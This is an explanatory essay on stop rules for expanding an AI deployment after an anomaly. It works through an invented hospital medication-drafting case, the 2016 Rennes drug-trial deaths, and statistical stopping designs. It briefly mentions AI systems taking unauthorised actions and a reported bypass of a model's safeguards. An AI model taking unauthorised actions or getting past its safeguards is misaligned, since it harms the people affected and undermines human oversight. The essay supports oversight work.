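# When to expand an AI deployment after a first serious anomaly

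## What a stop rule decides and what one event can show

Organisations usually begin using an artificial intelligence (AI) system in a trial that limits its users, tasks, places and permissions. If the trial goes well, they widen those limits. The decision is harder when an otherwise successful trial produces an anomaly, which is a harmful or unauthorised action by the system that its operators did not expect and cannot yet explain. The operators then have to decide whether to stop the system, continue within the same limits or expand its use. A stop rule settles part of that decision in advance by specifying what observation halts or limits a trial and who may restart it.

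Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system, and none fully specified when operation may resume. Deciding when to stop and when to resume therefore falls mostly to whoever runs the trial.

### The hospital and its four choices

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to draft medication orders on two wards. The system drafts 10,000 orders a month, and a staff member approves each one. In the first month, one order contains a tenfold overdose. The reviewer misses it and the dose reaches a patient. Nobody can work out why the system made the error. The hospital had already planned to expand to 100,000 orders a month.

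The dosing error and the human reviewer are both realistic. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reported research from the clinical AI company Doximity that found frequent dosing errors by general-purpose models, though Doximity was promoting its own dose-checking tool at the time. A doctor interviewed for Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* describes a hospital whose AI has "always had a human between the AI and the patient".

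The hospital now has four choices. It can stop the system on both wards, so that doctors write every order themselves, with whatever error rate they had before. It can also continue at reduced scope, continue at the current 10,000 orders a month on the same two wards, or expand as planned. If the hospital considers only whether to stop or carry on, it may expand without deciding separately whether it should.

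*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents that modify themselves, lists several ways an operator can reduce a system's scope: limiting the share of requests it receives, which users it serves, which tools and data it may use, how long it runs and how much it may spend. The hospital could drop one ward, or keep the system away from insulin and opioids. But it is guessing at which limits will help until it knows the root cause, which is the fault that, if removed, would have prevented the event, as distinct from the event's immediate trigger. If the fault lies in how the system reads patients' weights, taking away opioids leaves that fault in place for every other drug. Fewer patients face the risk, and perhaps the worst outcomes become less likely, but the rate of error per order may not change.

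### Why expansion needs more evidence than continuation

If the true rate is one such overdose per 10,000 orders, the hospital would see about one a month at the current scope and about ten a month after expanding. It might tolerate that rate for another few weeks with everyone watching, but the same rate can be intolerable at the larger volume.

The first month's evidence also applies less well to the expanded system, because it comes from two wards with a particular mix of patients. Expansion might bring in children, whose doses depend on weight, or people with failing kidneys, and a month on the original wards provides little evidence about either group. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for tying evidence about AI systems to deployment decisions, evaluates the whole configured system, meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and operating context. It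 records the configuration that each piece of evidence came from, and a change in configuration invalidates evidence in proportion to the size of the change. By that standard, expanding would invalidate a good part of the hospital's evidence, while continuing on the same wards would preserve most of it.

The reviewers already missed one overdose at 10,000 drafts a month. With ten times as many, they would give each draft less attention unless the hospital hired more reviewers. A system is also harder to withdraw when a whole hospital depends on it than when only two wards use it. Tarabichi, who works on AI at the hospital system MetroHealth, told HealthLeaders that people in his field launch new tools well but retire old ones badly.

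One reasonable argument for expansion is that ten times as many orders yield evidence ten times as fast. But the hospital can get some of that evidence without exposing patients to the system's errors. On the new wards, the system could draft orders that nobody carries out, and staff could compare them with what the doctors prescribed.

### The rate behind one overdose

The natural estimate is one in 10,000, or 100 per million orders, though it is very imprecise. Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that once at least one event has occurred, this proportion is the most likely value of the underlying risk.

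The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events in a month is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. The exact 95% interval for a count of one has two ends:

- The lower end is the μ at which one or more events would have only a 2.5% chance. That gives 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ is about 0.025.
- The upper end is the μ at which one event or none would have only a 2.5% chance. That gives e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ is about 5.57.

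Public health statisticians use the same figures for small counts. The State of Indiana's *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* lists them as 0.02532 and 5.57164. Divided by 10,000 orders, they show that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 557 overdoses per million orders.

| True rate per million orders | Chance of one or more overdoses in 10,000 orders | Chance of one or none in 10,000 orders | Expected overdoses a month at 100,000 orders |
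|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5% | over 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 63% | 74% | 10 |
| 557 | 99.6% | 2.5% | 56 |

The top of that range is 220 times the bottom. If the hospital expands, it may see one overdose every four months or nearly two a day, and it cannot tell which from the first month's count.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the hospital saw all of them. Software errors are often not independent, because the same kind of input produces the same mistake, so they occur in clusters. The hospital may also have missed some errors. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals, but a white paper from Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, explains that they are badly placed to notice harm from clinical AI tools, which are largely invisible to them. There may therefore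 have been other overdoses besides the one the hospital knows about.

The hospital can learn more from its log of corrected drafts than from the single overdose. Srivastava splits the expected loss per order into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the severity of that harm. The overdose reached the patient because the system made an error and the reviewer then missed it. If reviewers catch 90% of tenfold errors, one that got through suggests that the system drafted about ten. The other nine would be in the log, and ten events give a much better estimate of the error rate than one does.

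### The rule of three

If the month had passed without an overdose, the hospital would have needed a different calculation. The standard one is the rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% bound on its chance per trial is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the derivation. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

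Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans readable. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on the new agent covered 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions about 78% of the time. Eypasch and colleagues calculated the same bound for published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. It ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

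For the hospital, a clean first month would have given a one-sided upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. After one overdose, the matching bound is about 474 per million. The overdose raises the upper bound by little more than half, but it also rules out a rate of zero. A clean month would have been compatible with 30 overdoses a month at the planned volume, so the case for a tenfold expansion was weak even before the overdose. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes the general point that when nobody has yet observed an AI harm, the clean record is "absence of evidence" and reflects the limits of detection and reporting.

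Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that it ignores what people already know. Doctors knew the old contrast agent's risk and could reasonably start from a similar figure for the new one. Winkler and colleagues started with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without an event, the upper limit fell to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

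The hospital could do the same with its pre-launch tests, but an unexplained overdose is also evidence that those tests missed something. Until the hospital finds the root cause, it should give the tests less weight, though how much less is a matter of judgement.

Quigley and colleagues object for a different reason, that the rule of three makes before-and-after comparisons nearly hopeless. In one of their illustrations, a hospital misplaces two feeding tubes in 500 insertions, a risk of 0.4%. It then requires a radiologist to check each tube, and the next 125 insertions go without trouble. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, six times the old rate, even though the change may well have worked. Their alternative, 2/(5n), gives 0.32%, which they read as a reduction. The evidence for a reduction is weak, because 125 clean insertions would occur about 61% of the time at the old rate.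 For a hospital that has just had an overdose, the pessimistic bound is the safer guide to expanding. How much clean exposure it needs, meaning operation without a further serious event, has to be calculated separately.

### Pausing needlessly and continuing wrongly

With the rate this uncertain, the hospital can make either of two errors. The first is a false alarm, which means pausing some or all operation to investigate when the system did not cause the event or the event would not have recurred. For example, a clerk may have typed the wrong weight into the patient's record while the system's arithmetic was correct. The second is continuing wrongly, which means keeping or widening the system's scope while a fault that will do more harm remains.

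Perez uses the stop button on an escalator to illustrate both errors, failing to stop and stopping needlessly. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the button; he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can also injure riders, because the escalator stops immediately. Stopping a hospital ward's ordering system in the middle of a shift carries a similar risk. Which error does more harm depends on figures specific to each trial.

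A stop rule sets the balance between the two. Suppose the hospital pauses at the first overdose in any month. It would pause in about 1% of months if the true rate were 1 per million, and in 63% if it were 100 per million. If it waits for a second overdose in the same month, it would almost never pause at the lower rate, but it would pause in only 26% of months at the higher one. Either rule is defensible, but the hospital has to choose before it sees the count. Otherwise it will be inclined to raise the threshold to two after one overdose, and nobody can calculate the error rate of a threshold that moves.

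### Why the rule has to exist beforehand

Financial pressure works in the same direction. By the time of the overdose, the hospital may have signed a contract for 100,000 orders a month and planned its staffing around it, and the people who promised the expansion will probably be present when it is reviewed. Before the trial, they have almost nothing to lose by agreeing to a pause.

How people will judge the overdose afterwards is harder to predict, because it depends on what happens to the patient. They will see a near miss that the ward handled well if the patient recovers, and a system that was never ready if the patient dies. But the order was the same in both cases, and so is the evidence about the next 10,000 orders. The value of a pause is also hard to judge. If no more overdoses follow, the hospital may have stopped a dangerous system or there may have been nothing to stop, and people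 who wanted the expansion will favour the second explanation.

The easiest way to avoid a stop rule is to reclassify the event. The hospital can call it human error because the reviewer approved the order, a data problem because the weight field was ambiguous, or not serious because the patient went home on time. Any of these might be true, which makes them tempting. Classifications can differ even when the definitions are written in advance. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories sort AI incidents under such definitions, and their classifications matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system and in about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. A hospital with no written definitions and an expansion at stake should expect less agreement. A rule can at least keep the pause in force during the dispute and give the decision to someone outside it. Srivastava's design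 requirements include never treating an unresolved question as safe.

A dispute in June 2026 gives some idea of the alternative. By Perez's account, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass. The dispute did not involve an anomaly, but the two sides were arguing over what evidence justifies a stop while the service was already down.

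Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some hospitals now design the off switch for an AI tool before launch. Someone must still have the authority and a reason to use the switch. Perez found a stop in only 241 of 1,213 AI incidents, not counting systems that their owners withdrew after the harm was complete. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers made 209 of those stops, and the other 32 were built-in technical stops. AI developers' own written commitments can also be incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a detailed process for pausing development of a dangerous model, but finds no provision for withdrawing one already in use.

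A stop rule that lists foreseen faults in advance will miss an anomaly, which is by definition something the operators did not expect. The hospital can avoid this problem by describing the harm and leaving out the cause. For example, the rule could cover "any order of ten times the intended dose or more that reaches a patient", whatever the reason the system wrote it. One such order could freeze the expansion and halt drafting on both wards, and a senior pharmacist who had no part in buying the system would control the restart. Such a rule will sometimes stop a sound system, so it should also state what evidence the hospital must show before the system resumes or its scope grows.

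## The 2016 Rennes drug trial: dosing continued after the first illness

A drug trial in Rennes, France, had no rule of this kind in January 2016. Biotrial, a company that runs trials for drug makers, was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese firm Bial, on healthy volunteers. One fell ill on a Sunday, and the rest of his group took their next dose on Monday morning, more than ten hours after he reached hospital. He died the following Sunday, and four others suffered brain damage, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016).

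Government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel (2016) reconstructed the week for the official inquiry, *Enquete sur des incidents graves*, using interviews, medical files and timelines from Biotrial and the hospital. A committee of scientists investigated the cause for ANSM, the French medicines regulator, in *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016).

### The doses already passed

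BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a signalling molecule in the body that acts much like the compounds in cannabis. Bial hoped to use it mainly against nerve pain. Most volunteers took part in groups of eight, six on the drug and two on a placebo, and the dose rose from group to group. Eight groups took single doses, from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. Twelve other people took 40 mg twice, once fasting and once after breakfast. From October 2015, successive groups took 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg a day for ten days.

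By Christmas, 84 people had taken the drug and none had suffered a serious adverse event, which in drug trials means one that kills, endangers life, disables or puts someone in hospital. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of up to 3.6% per person. But nobody had yet taken 50 mg a day, the dose planned for January, so the record was weaker evidence about the risk to the next group than about the risk at doses already tested.

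Some volunteers on 10 mg a day had experienced headaches and trouble with their vision. The symptoms passed and did not recur at 20 mg. D'Autume and Duhamel did not think the symptoms should have stopped the trial, but they thought Biotrial should have watched later volunteers more closely for neurological problems.

The step to 50 mg was the steepest in this part of the trial. Each earlier step had doubled the dose, but this one multiplied it by 2.5, even though 5 mg already blocked nearly all of the enzyme. Bial and Biotrial chose the dose before the blood measurements from the 20 mg group were ready, as the trial's protocol allowed. Bial argued that 50 mg a day should produce roughly the same exposure as a single 85 mg dose, because the drug had built up in the blood by a factor of about 1.7 at 10 mg a day. Six people had taken 100 mg at once without notable trouble. This argument is reasonable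 as long as the build-up stays proportional to the dose, but the committee thought it might not stay proportional above about 40 mg. Bial disagreed, and the inspectors could not settle the question.

Comparing daily doses with a single dose also leaves out harm that adds up over days. Each person on 20 mg a day took 200 mg in total. The 50 mg group started on 6 January and passed that total with its fifth dose, on 10 January. The committee concluded that the toxicity was cumulative, according to the summary in *The Rennes Disaster* (2017). If so, continuing at the same daily dose was a kind of expansion, because each new dose raised the volunteers' total further above any that Biotrial had tested.

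### Sunday 10 January

The volunteers began taking their fifth dose at 8 a.m. At about 9 a.m., one man reported a minor complaint that did not suggest a problem in the brain. Two hours later he had a different symptom, which in hindsight might have suggested one, but it had gone when the duty doctor checked an hour later. The doctor saw him walking about between 3 and 4 p.m. and did not examine him, as he did not seem confused. He then slept until 6.30 p.m. The other volunteers noticed his condition and alerted a member of staff.

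A second duty doctor, who had just come on shift, examined the man, found alarming signs and phoned the trial doctor on call, who asked for another examination half an hour later. The man's condition had not changed, and at about 8 p.m. the on-call doctor consulted a colleague and decided to send him to hospital. They did not think he needed medical staff in the ambulance. The letter sent with him mentioned a possible link to the drug. At 8.40 p.m. the on-call doctor told the colleague who was due to give the next morning's doses that the man was on his way to hospital.

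At about ten, a hospital doctor rang Biotrial to say that the man was going to have a brain scan, and to ask if Biotrial could take him back for observation because the hospital was short of beds. The duty doctor refused because Biotrial could not monitor him properly. Nobody at Biotrial rang the hospital for news until about nine the next morning.

### Monday 11 January

The man did not improve overnight. At 7.30 a.m. the emergency department called the neurology trainee back and asked again for an urgent MRI scan, which the hospital could not do at night. At 7.55 Biotrial's duty doctor briefed the colleague taking over and mentioned having refused to take the man back. At 8.00 the seven remaining volunteers, five of whom were on the drug, began taking their sixth dose.

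One of the five reported unusual sensations at 8.22, and a doctor examined him and found nothing wrong. When a Biotrial doctor finally rang the hospital, staff said the sick man was having his MRI and that someone would call back. The sick man's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 15 (fully alert) down to 3, fell from 14 at 5.12 a.m. to 8 by 9.56. The hospital rang at ten with a diagnosis and asked for information about the drug. At about noon Biotrial's lead doctor on the trial went to intensive care, where the specialist suspected a form of brain swelling and named the drug as a possible cause. Biotrial then checked the code that showed who was on placebo, found that the man had taken the drug, and stopped all dosing that afternoon after talking to Bial.

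Staff told d'Autume and Duhamel that on Monday morning they had expected the man to come back, the hospital had not called them, and "nobody asked the question". Biotrial's doctors had raised a possible link to the drug in the transfer letter on Sunday evening, but nobody connected it with the doses due twelve hours later. ANSM's committee inferred from the Monday doses that Biotrial had not at first thought such a link possible, though the letter suggests that it had.

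On Tuesday a second volunteer developed symptoms. That evening the man who had reported sensations on Monday said his symptoms had begun on Friday, two days before the first illness. Biotrial had questioned the volunteers every morning, but the inspectors point out that people in such trials tend to under-report side effects. On Wednesday this man's scan showed the same lesions as the first man's. By Friday all six people who had taken 50 mg were in hospital, including one who never had symptoms. It is hard to know how much of the damage came from the sixth dose, since at least one volunteer was unwell before it.

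### What the inspectors faulted

Under the protocol, Bial and Biotrial would not raise the dose further if four of the eight volunteers in a group had "severe" reactions of the same kind. A severe reaction stops someone from carrying out normal activities, and in trial terminology it is less grave than a serious one. Two of the eight were on placebo, so in effect four of the six people taking the drug had to react this way. In Rennes this threshold could not have been met before Wednesday afternoon, when a doctor found a fourth volunteer unwell, two days after Biotrial had stopped dosing. It also applied only to raising the dose, not to repeating the same dose the next morning. Neither the protocol nor Biotrial's many written procedures contained any instruction for a serious event, although other protocols for the same class of drug did. The inspectors found that this protocol broke no regulation,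 and they criticized the regulations partly for that reason.

They found three major failings in what Biotrial did:

- It gave the Monday doses without asking how the man in hospital was.
- It did not tell the other volunteers about him or ask if they still wanted to take part, although their consent form promised them any significant new information.
- It did not make a formal report to the regulator until Thursday, three days after the halt. The inspectors held Bial responsible for this delay too, and considered it less grave than the first two failings.

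Biotrial rejected all three. It argued that no law obliged it to ask the hospital for news, that the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep it informed, and that no significant medical information existed before nine on Monday. The timeline partly supports the last argument, because the low coma score came nearly two hours after the doses. Had Biotrial called at 7.45, it would have learned that the man was no better after a night in hospital and that his doctors were worried enough to recall the neurologist. This would not have shown that the drug was to blame, but it was ample reason to wait a few hours. The healthy volunteers had nothing to gain from the next dose, and a delay would have disrupted little more than Biotrial's schedule.

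Biotrial explained the late report by saying that the halt was only a precaution, and so not the kind of safety measure that a company must report at once. Anyone writing a rule has to anticipate this kind of reclassification.

Waiting to learn the cause would have taken far longer than a few hours. After three months and more than 600 hours of expert work, the committee had only a most likely hypothesis, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin (2016), that the drug was toxic because it bound to other structures in brain cells. The drug was not very selective. In laboratory tests it began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked its target, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug.

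### London in 2006

Ten years earlier, another trial had harmed a whole group within hours. Eight men took part in the first human test of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Staff gave six of them the drug and two a placebo, at ten-minute intervals (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025, *Sentinel Dosing*), so the eighth man's infusion began 70 minutes after the first man's. All six who received the drug had a violent immune reaction and went to intensive care, and one later lost parts of his fingers.

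The spacing gave staff almost no time to recognise the first reaction and protect the men still waiting. In Rennes, Biotrial had nearly twelve hours between the call for an ambulance and the next dose, but no rule required anyone to use that time to assess the illness and protect the other volunteers.

European guidance had recommended since 2007 that one volunteer in each group take a new drug before the others, a practice called sentinel dosing. In Rennes, Bial and Biotrial did this only for the first group, at 0.25 mg.

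### The revised European rules

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the first trials of a drug in humans, replaced that guidance in February 2018. The agency now expects sentinel dosing in every group, whether its members take one dose or several. If the trial uses a placebo, one person on the drug and one on placebo may go first together. The drug company then waits, and must review all the data from the first volunteers before dosing the rest. The agency sets no fixed waiting time because the right length depends on how long the drug acts and how uncertain its effects are.

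A similar review takes place between groups. The company must have the previous group's safety data before the next group starts, and should look at all earlier groups together in case an effect appeared late. It may sometimes go ahead with incomplete blood measurements, so the revision might not have prevented the choice Bial made in December 2015. The company must also set a maximum exposure in advance and consider the point at which the drug fully blocks its target, so Bial would have had to explain why it was testing ten times the dose needed for full blocking.

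The protocol must contain stopping rules for the individual volunteer, the group, the move to a higher dose or a new part of the trial, and the whole trial. In healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that is "at least possibly related" to the drug, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group, even if they affect different organs. By this standard, Biotrial would have had to stop the trial on Sunday evening, based on its own letter. The company should also tell participants about a serious reaction before their next planned dose.

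The weak point is the word "related", because the people running the trial decide whether the drug could be responsible. Even after the death, Biotrial maintained that the link to the drug had not been in question when it halted the dosing. France has had a stricter rule since March 2016. Any serious event that puts a volunteer in hospital during a first trial in humans suspends the trial, whatever the suspected cause. This will produce false alarms, and d'Autume and Duhamel give the example of a volunteer who has a road accident. They also considered whether a company might delay sending a sick volunteer to hospital to avoid the suspension, and thought the risk small.

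### What has to happen before dosing resumes

The European Medicines Agency lets a company resume on its own authority only if the protocol stated in advance the conditions for restarting after that kind of stop, and a review finds that they are fully met. Otherwise the company must submit a substantial amendment, a change to the protocol that the regulator has to approve. The amendment must justify the proposed dose and the decision to continue, and set out any changes such as extra monitoring. If a group has met one of the rules against raising the dose, any new group must receive a lower dose than that group did.

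The company has to make a case for continuing, but it does not have to find the root cause. If the company did not foresee the event, which will nearly always be true of an anomaly, someone else has to accept the case.

The French inspectors considered the same problem for their country's stricter rule. They wanted a trial to restart quickly when the company could reasonably rule out a link to the drug and the volunteer's condition gave no cause for concern. The regulator could make that decision, which would protect volunteers better but take longer, or the company and the trial's doctors could make it, record their evidence and send it to the regulator at once. The inspectors preferred the second option, which is surprising because those same parties had reported three days late in Rennes. It also relies on the regulator reading the evidence quickly enough to intervene. The inspectors doubted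 that an independent committee could manage a fast restart, and noted that nobody in Rennes could have convened one before Monday's doses.

### Is sentinel dosing excessive?

Bonate and colleagues, writing for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, object to requiring sentinel dosing in every trial. It makes trials slower and more expensive, and they consider it pointless for some drugs, such as a modified form of one already on the market. Serious harm in these trials is rare. At one Pfizer unit, 34 of 11,028 healthy participants had a serious adverse event, and the drug was responsible in 11 of those cases. Testing a drug on one volunteer first can also miss serious harm. If the drug seriously harms one person in ten, the first volunteer will probably be fine, which may falsely reassure the company.

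The arithmetic is correct, but detection is only part of the purpose. Suppose six people are to take a drug that harms each with probability p, and that the harm shows up during the waiting period. If all six take it together, the expected number harmed is 6p. If one takes it first and the other five take it only if that person stays well, the expected number is p + (1 − p) × 5p, or 6p − 5p².

| Chance of serious harm per person | Expected number harmed, all six together | Expected number harmed, one first |
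|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Sentinel dosing therefore protects the other volunteers well against common harms but almost not at all against rare ones. TGN1412 belongs in the top row, and Bonate and colleagues accept that a sentinel would have spared the other volunteers. But nobody knows which row a drug belongs in before the first dose.

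They also overstate the European rule when they write that it leaves no choice about using sentinels. The European Medicines Agency allows a company to omit them if it gives a clear scientific reason. The agency wants reasons for omitting a sentinel, while the American authors would ask for reasons to include one, and they list the features of a drug that should count. BIA 10-2474 had several of them: poor selectivity, a steep response to small increases in dose, and a tendency to bind tightly to its target. Yet Bial did not consider it a high-risk drug, and the French regulator did not challenge that judgement. A risk-based approach depends on someone getting this assessment right beforehand.

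Heuberger, Jongh and colleagues (2025) have since proposed an algorithm for deciding which groups need a sentinel. Hinder and Sinha (2025), in *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, want the algorithm to account for breakdown products that accumulate only when people take a drug repeatedly. They cite BIA 10-2474 as an example, although ANSM's committee thought its breakdown products were unlikely to have caused the illnesses.

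Bonate and colleagues' broader point about repeated doses does apply to Rennes. They think it unclear that a sentinel would have helped, because the first man fell ill on the fifth day. A volunteer who took one 50 mg dose a day ahead of the others would almost certainly have seemed fine. To protect the group, the sentinel would have had to stay at least five days ahead, which would have delayed each new dose by most of a week. Five of the six people on the drug were harmed, so a sentinel picked at random from the six would have had about a five in six chance of being one of the five.

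## Statistical stopping rules in clinical trials

The Rennes protocol contained no instruction for a serious reaction. Cancer researchers have long used a design that contains an exact one. In the 3+3 design, a team gives a new drug to patients in groups of three and counts "dose-limiting toxicities", side effects bad enough to count against raising the dose. The team defines these before the trial, often as any side effect of grade 3 or higher on a scale that runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The participants are cancer patients, and their doctors expect some of them to react. At each dose the team follows three rules:

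- If none of the three patients reacts, the next three get a higher dose.
- If one reacts, three more patients get the same dose, and the team goes higher only if none of those three reacts.
- If two or more patients at the same dose react, the team stops raising the dose.

### The chance of going higher after one reaction

Suppose every patient at a given dose has the same chance p of reacting. The team can reach the next dose in two ways. All three patients may stay well, which has probability (1 − p)^3. Or exactly one of the three may react, with probability 3p(1 − p)^2, and the next three may all stay well, with probability (1 − p)^3. The total chance of raising the dose is therefore

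(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3.

Once one of the first three patients has reacted, the dose can be raised only if none of the next three reacts. The chance of raising it therefore falls to (1 − p)^3, where p is each patient's chance of reacting.

| True reaction rate | Chance of raising the dose, at the outset | Chance once one of the first three has reacted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 73% |
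| 30% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 17% | 12.5% |

The table shows both kinds of error. If a dose with a 10% reaction rate is acceptable, the team wrongly stops raising the dose 9% of the time. If a dose with a 50% rate is unacceptable, the team wrongly goes higher 17% of the time. After one reaction, the first error rises to 27% and the second falls to 12.5%. The rule becomes more cautious, but a fairly dangerous dose can still pass because three patients may all stay well by luck. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016) calculated in *AplusB*, a paper on software for analysing such designs, that one reaction in six patients is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 64%.

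The team has an even chance of getting past a dose with a true reaction rate of 29.7%, which Wheeler and colleagues call the tipping point. Errors also build up from one dose to the next. In one of their scenarios, four doses have true reaction rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. By the formula above, the team has a 97% chance of getting past the first dose, 91% past the second and 43% past the third, so it has a 38% chance of giving patients the 60% dose. Yet half of trials in this scenario would settle on the 10% dose, even though the next dose's 33% rate is close to what cancer researchers usually accept.

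### Designs that are replacing 3+3

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that the 3+3 design is sub-optimal. One weakness is that the team bases each decision only on results at the current dose. In the continual reassessment method, the main alternative, the team starts with an assumed curve linking dose to reaction rate and re-estimates it as results come in. The next patients get the dose whose estimated rate is closest to a chosen target. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* reports that, in simulations, such designs find the target dose more often and give fewer patients too much or too little of the drug.

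Doctors have been slow to adopt model-based designs. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) write in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* that the model needs refitting throughout the trial and that many practitioners see its decisions as coming from a black box. The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) is a compromise in which statisticians work out the cut-offs beforehand and doctors only consult a table. With a target reaction rate of 30% and the usual settings, the team raises the dose if at most 23.6% of patients at the current dose have reacted, lowers it if at least 35.8% have, and otherwise keeps it the same. After one reaction in three patients, the next patients get the same dose, as they would under 3+3. After two in six, a BOIN team collects more data at that dose, while a 3+3 team stops raising the dose.

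Li and colleagues found that 74% of the dose-escalation trials published between 2020 and 2022 used 3+3. In *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of a later sample of protocols, from 2021 to 2024, used 3+3 and 32% used BOIN. The later sample covered only industry trials, so the drop from 74% to 40% may exaggerate how fast practice has changed. In *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) suggested that 3+3 may have survived purely because it is easy to explain. That is a real advantage in a stopping rule, because a duty doctor may have to apply it on a Sunday evening.

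All of these designs count only toxicity. Mukherjee (2026) points out in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* that this approach can find the highest tolerable dose but not the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm. Since 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been pressing cancer researchers to look for the dose with the best balance.

### Why repeated looks produce false alarms

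Large trials usually compare a treated group with a control group over months or years, and someone checks the results at intervals in case the answer is already clear. The usual measure is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a single test of a treatment with no effect gives a false positive (a false alarm, if the test is for harm) 5% of the time.

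Each extra look at a trial's data raises the risk of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). Successive looks at one trial share much of their data, so the rate for five looks is lower, about 14%. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the rate for ten looks was 19%.

In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two treatments that each worked in 30% of patients. When each group had 143 patients, about 41% of the planned number, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29. The p-value was 0.042, and a team that stopped the trial then would have reported a difference that did not exist. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.21.

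### Boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to make the threshold at each look stricter, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at or near 5%. Statisticians have proposed several ways to divide up that 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists these p-value thresholds for a trial with five looks:

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
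| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The first two rules are easiest to compare by z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. Under Pocock's rule, the team stops if z passes about 2.41 at any of five looks. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the threshold at look k is about 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. This makes early stopping almost impossible unless the effect is very large, but the last test is nearly as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks. Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier, but a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 0.03 has failed, which many doctors find hard to accept. Haybittle-Peto is the simplest rule to remember, though it lets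 the overall false-positive rate rise slightly above 5%.

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods were designed for a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but committees rarely meet on schedule. Alpha spending solves this problem. Alpha is the total chance of a false positive the team will accept. A spending function, chosen before the trial, sets how much of alpha the team may have used once a given fraction of the planned data has arrived. If a meeting planned for the halfway point takes place with 53% of the data, the statistician recalculates the threshold for 53%. Suppose a team plans three equally spaced looks and accepts a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary spends 0.03% at the first look, 0.69% at the second and 1.78% at the third.

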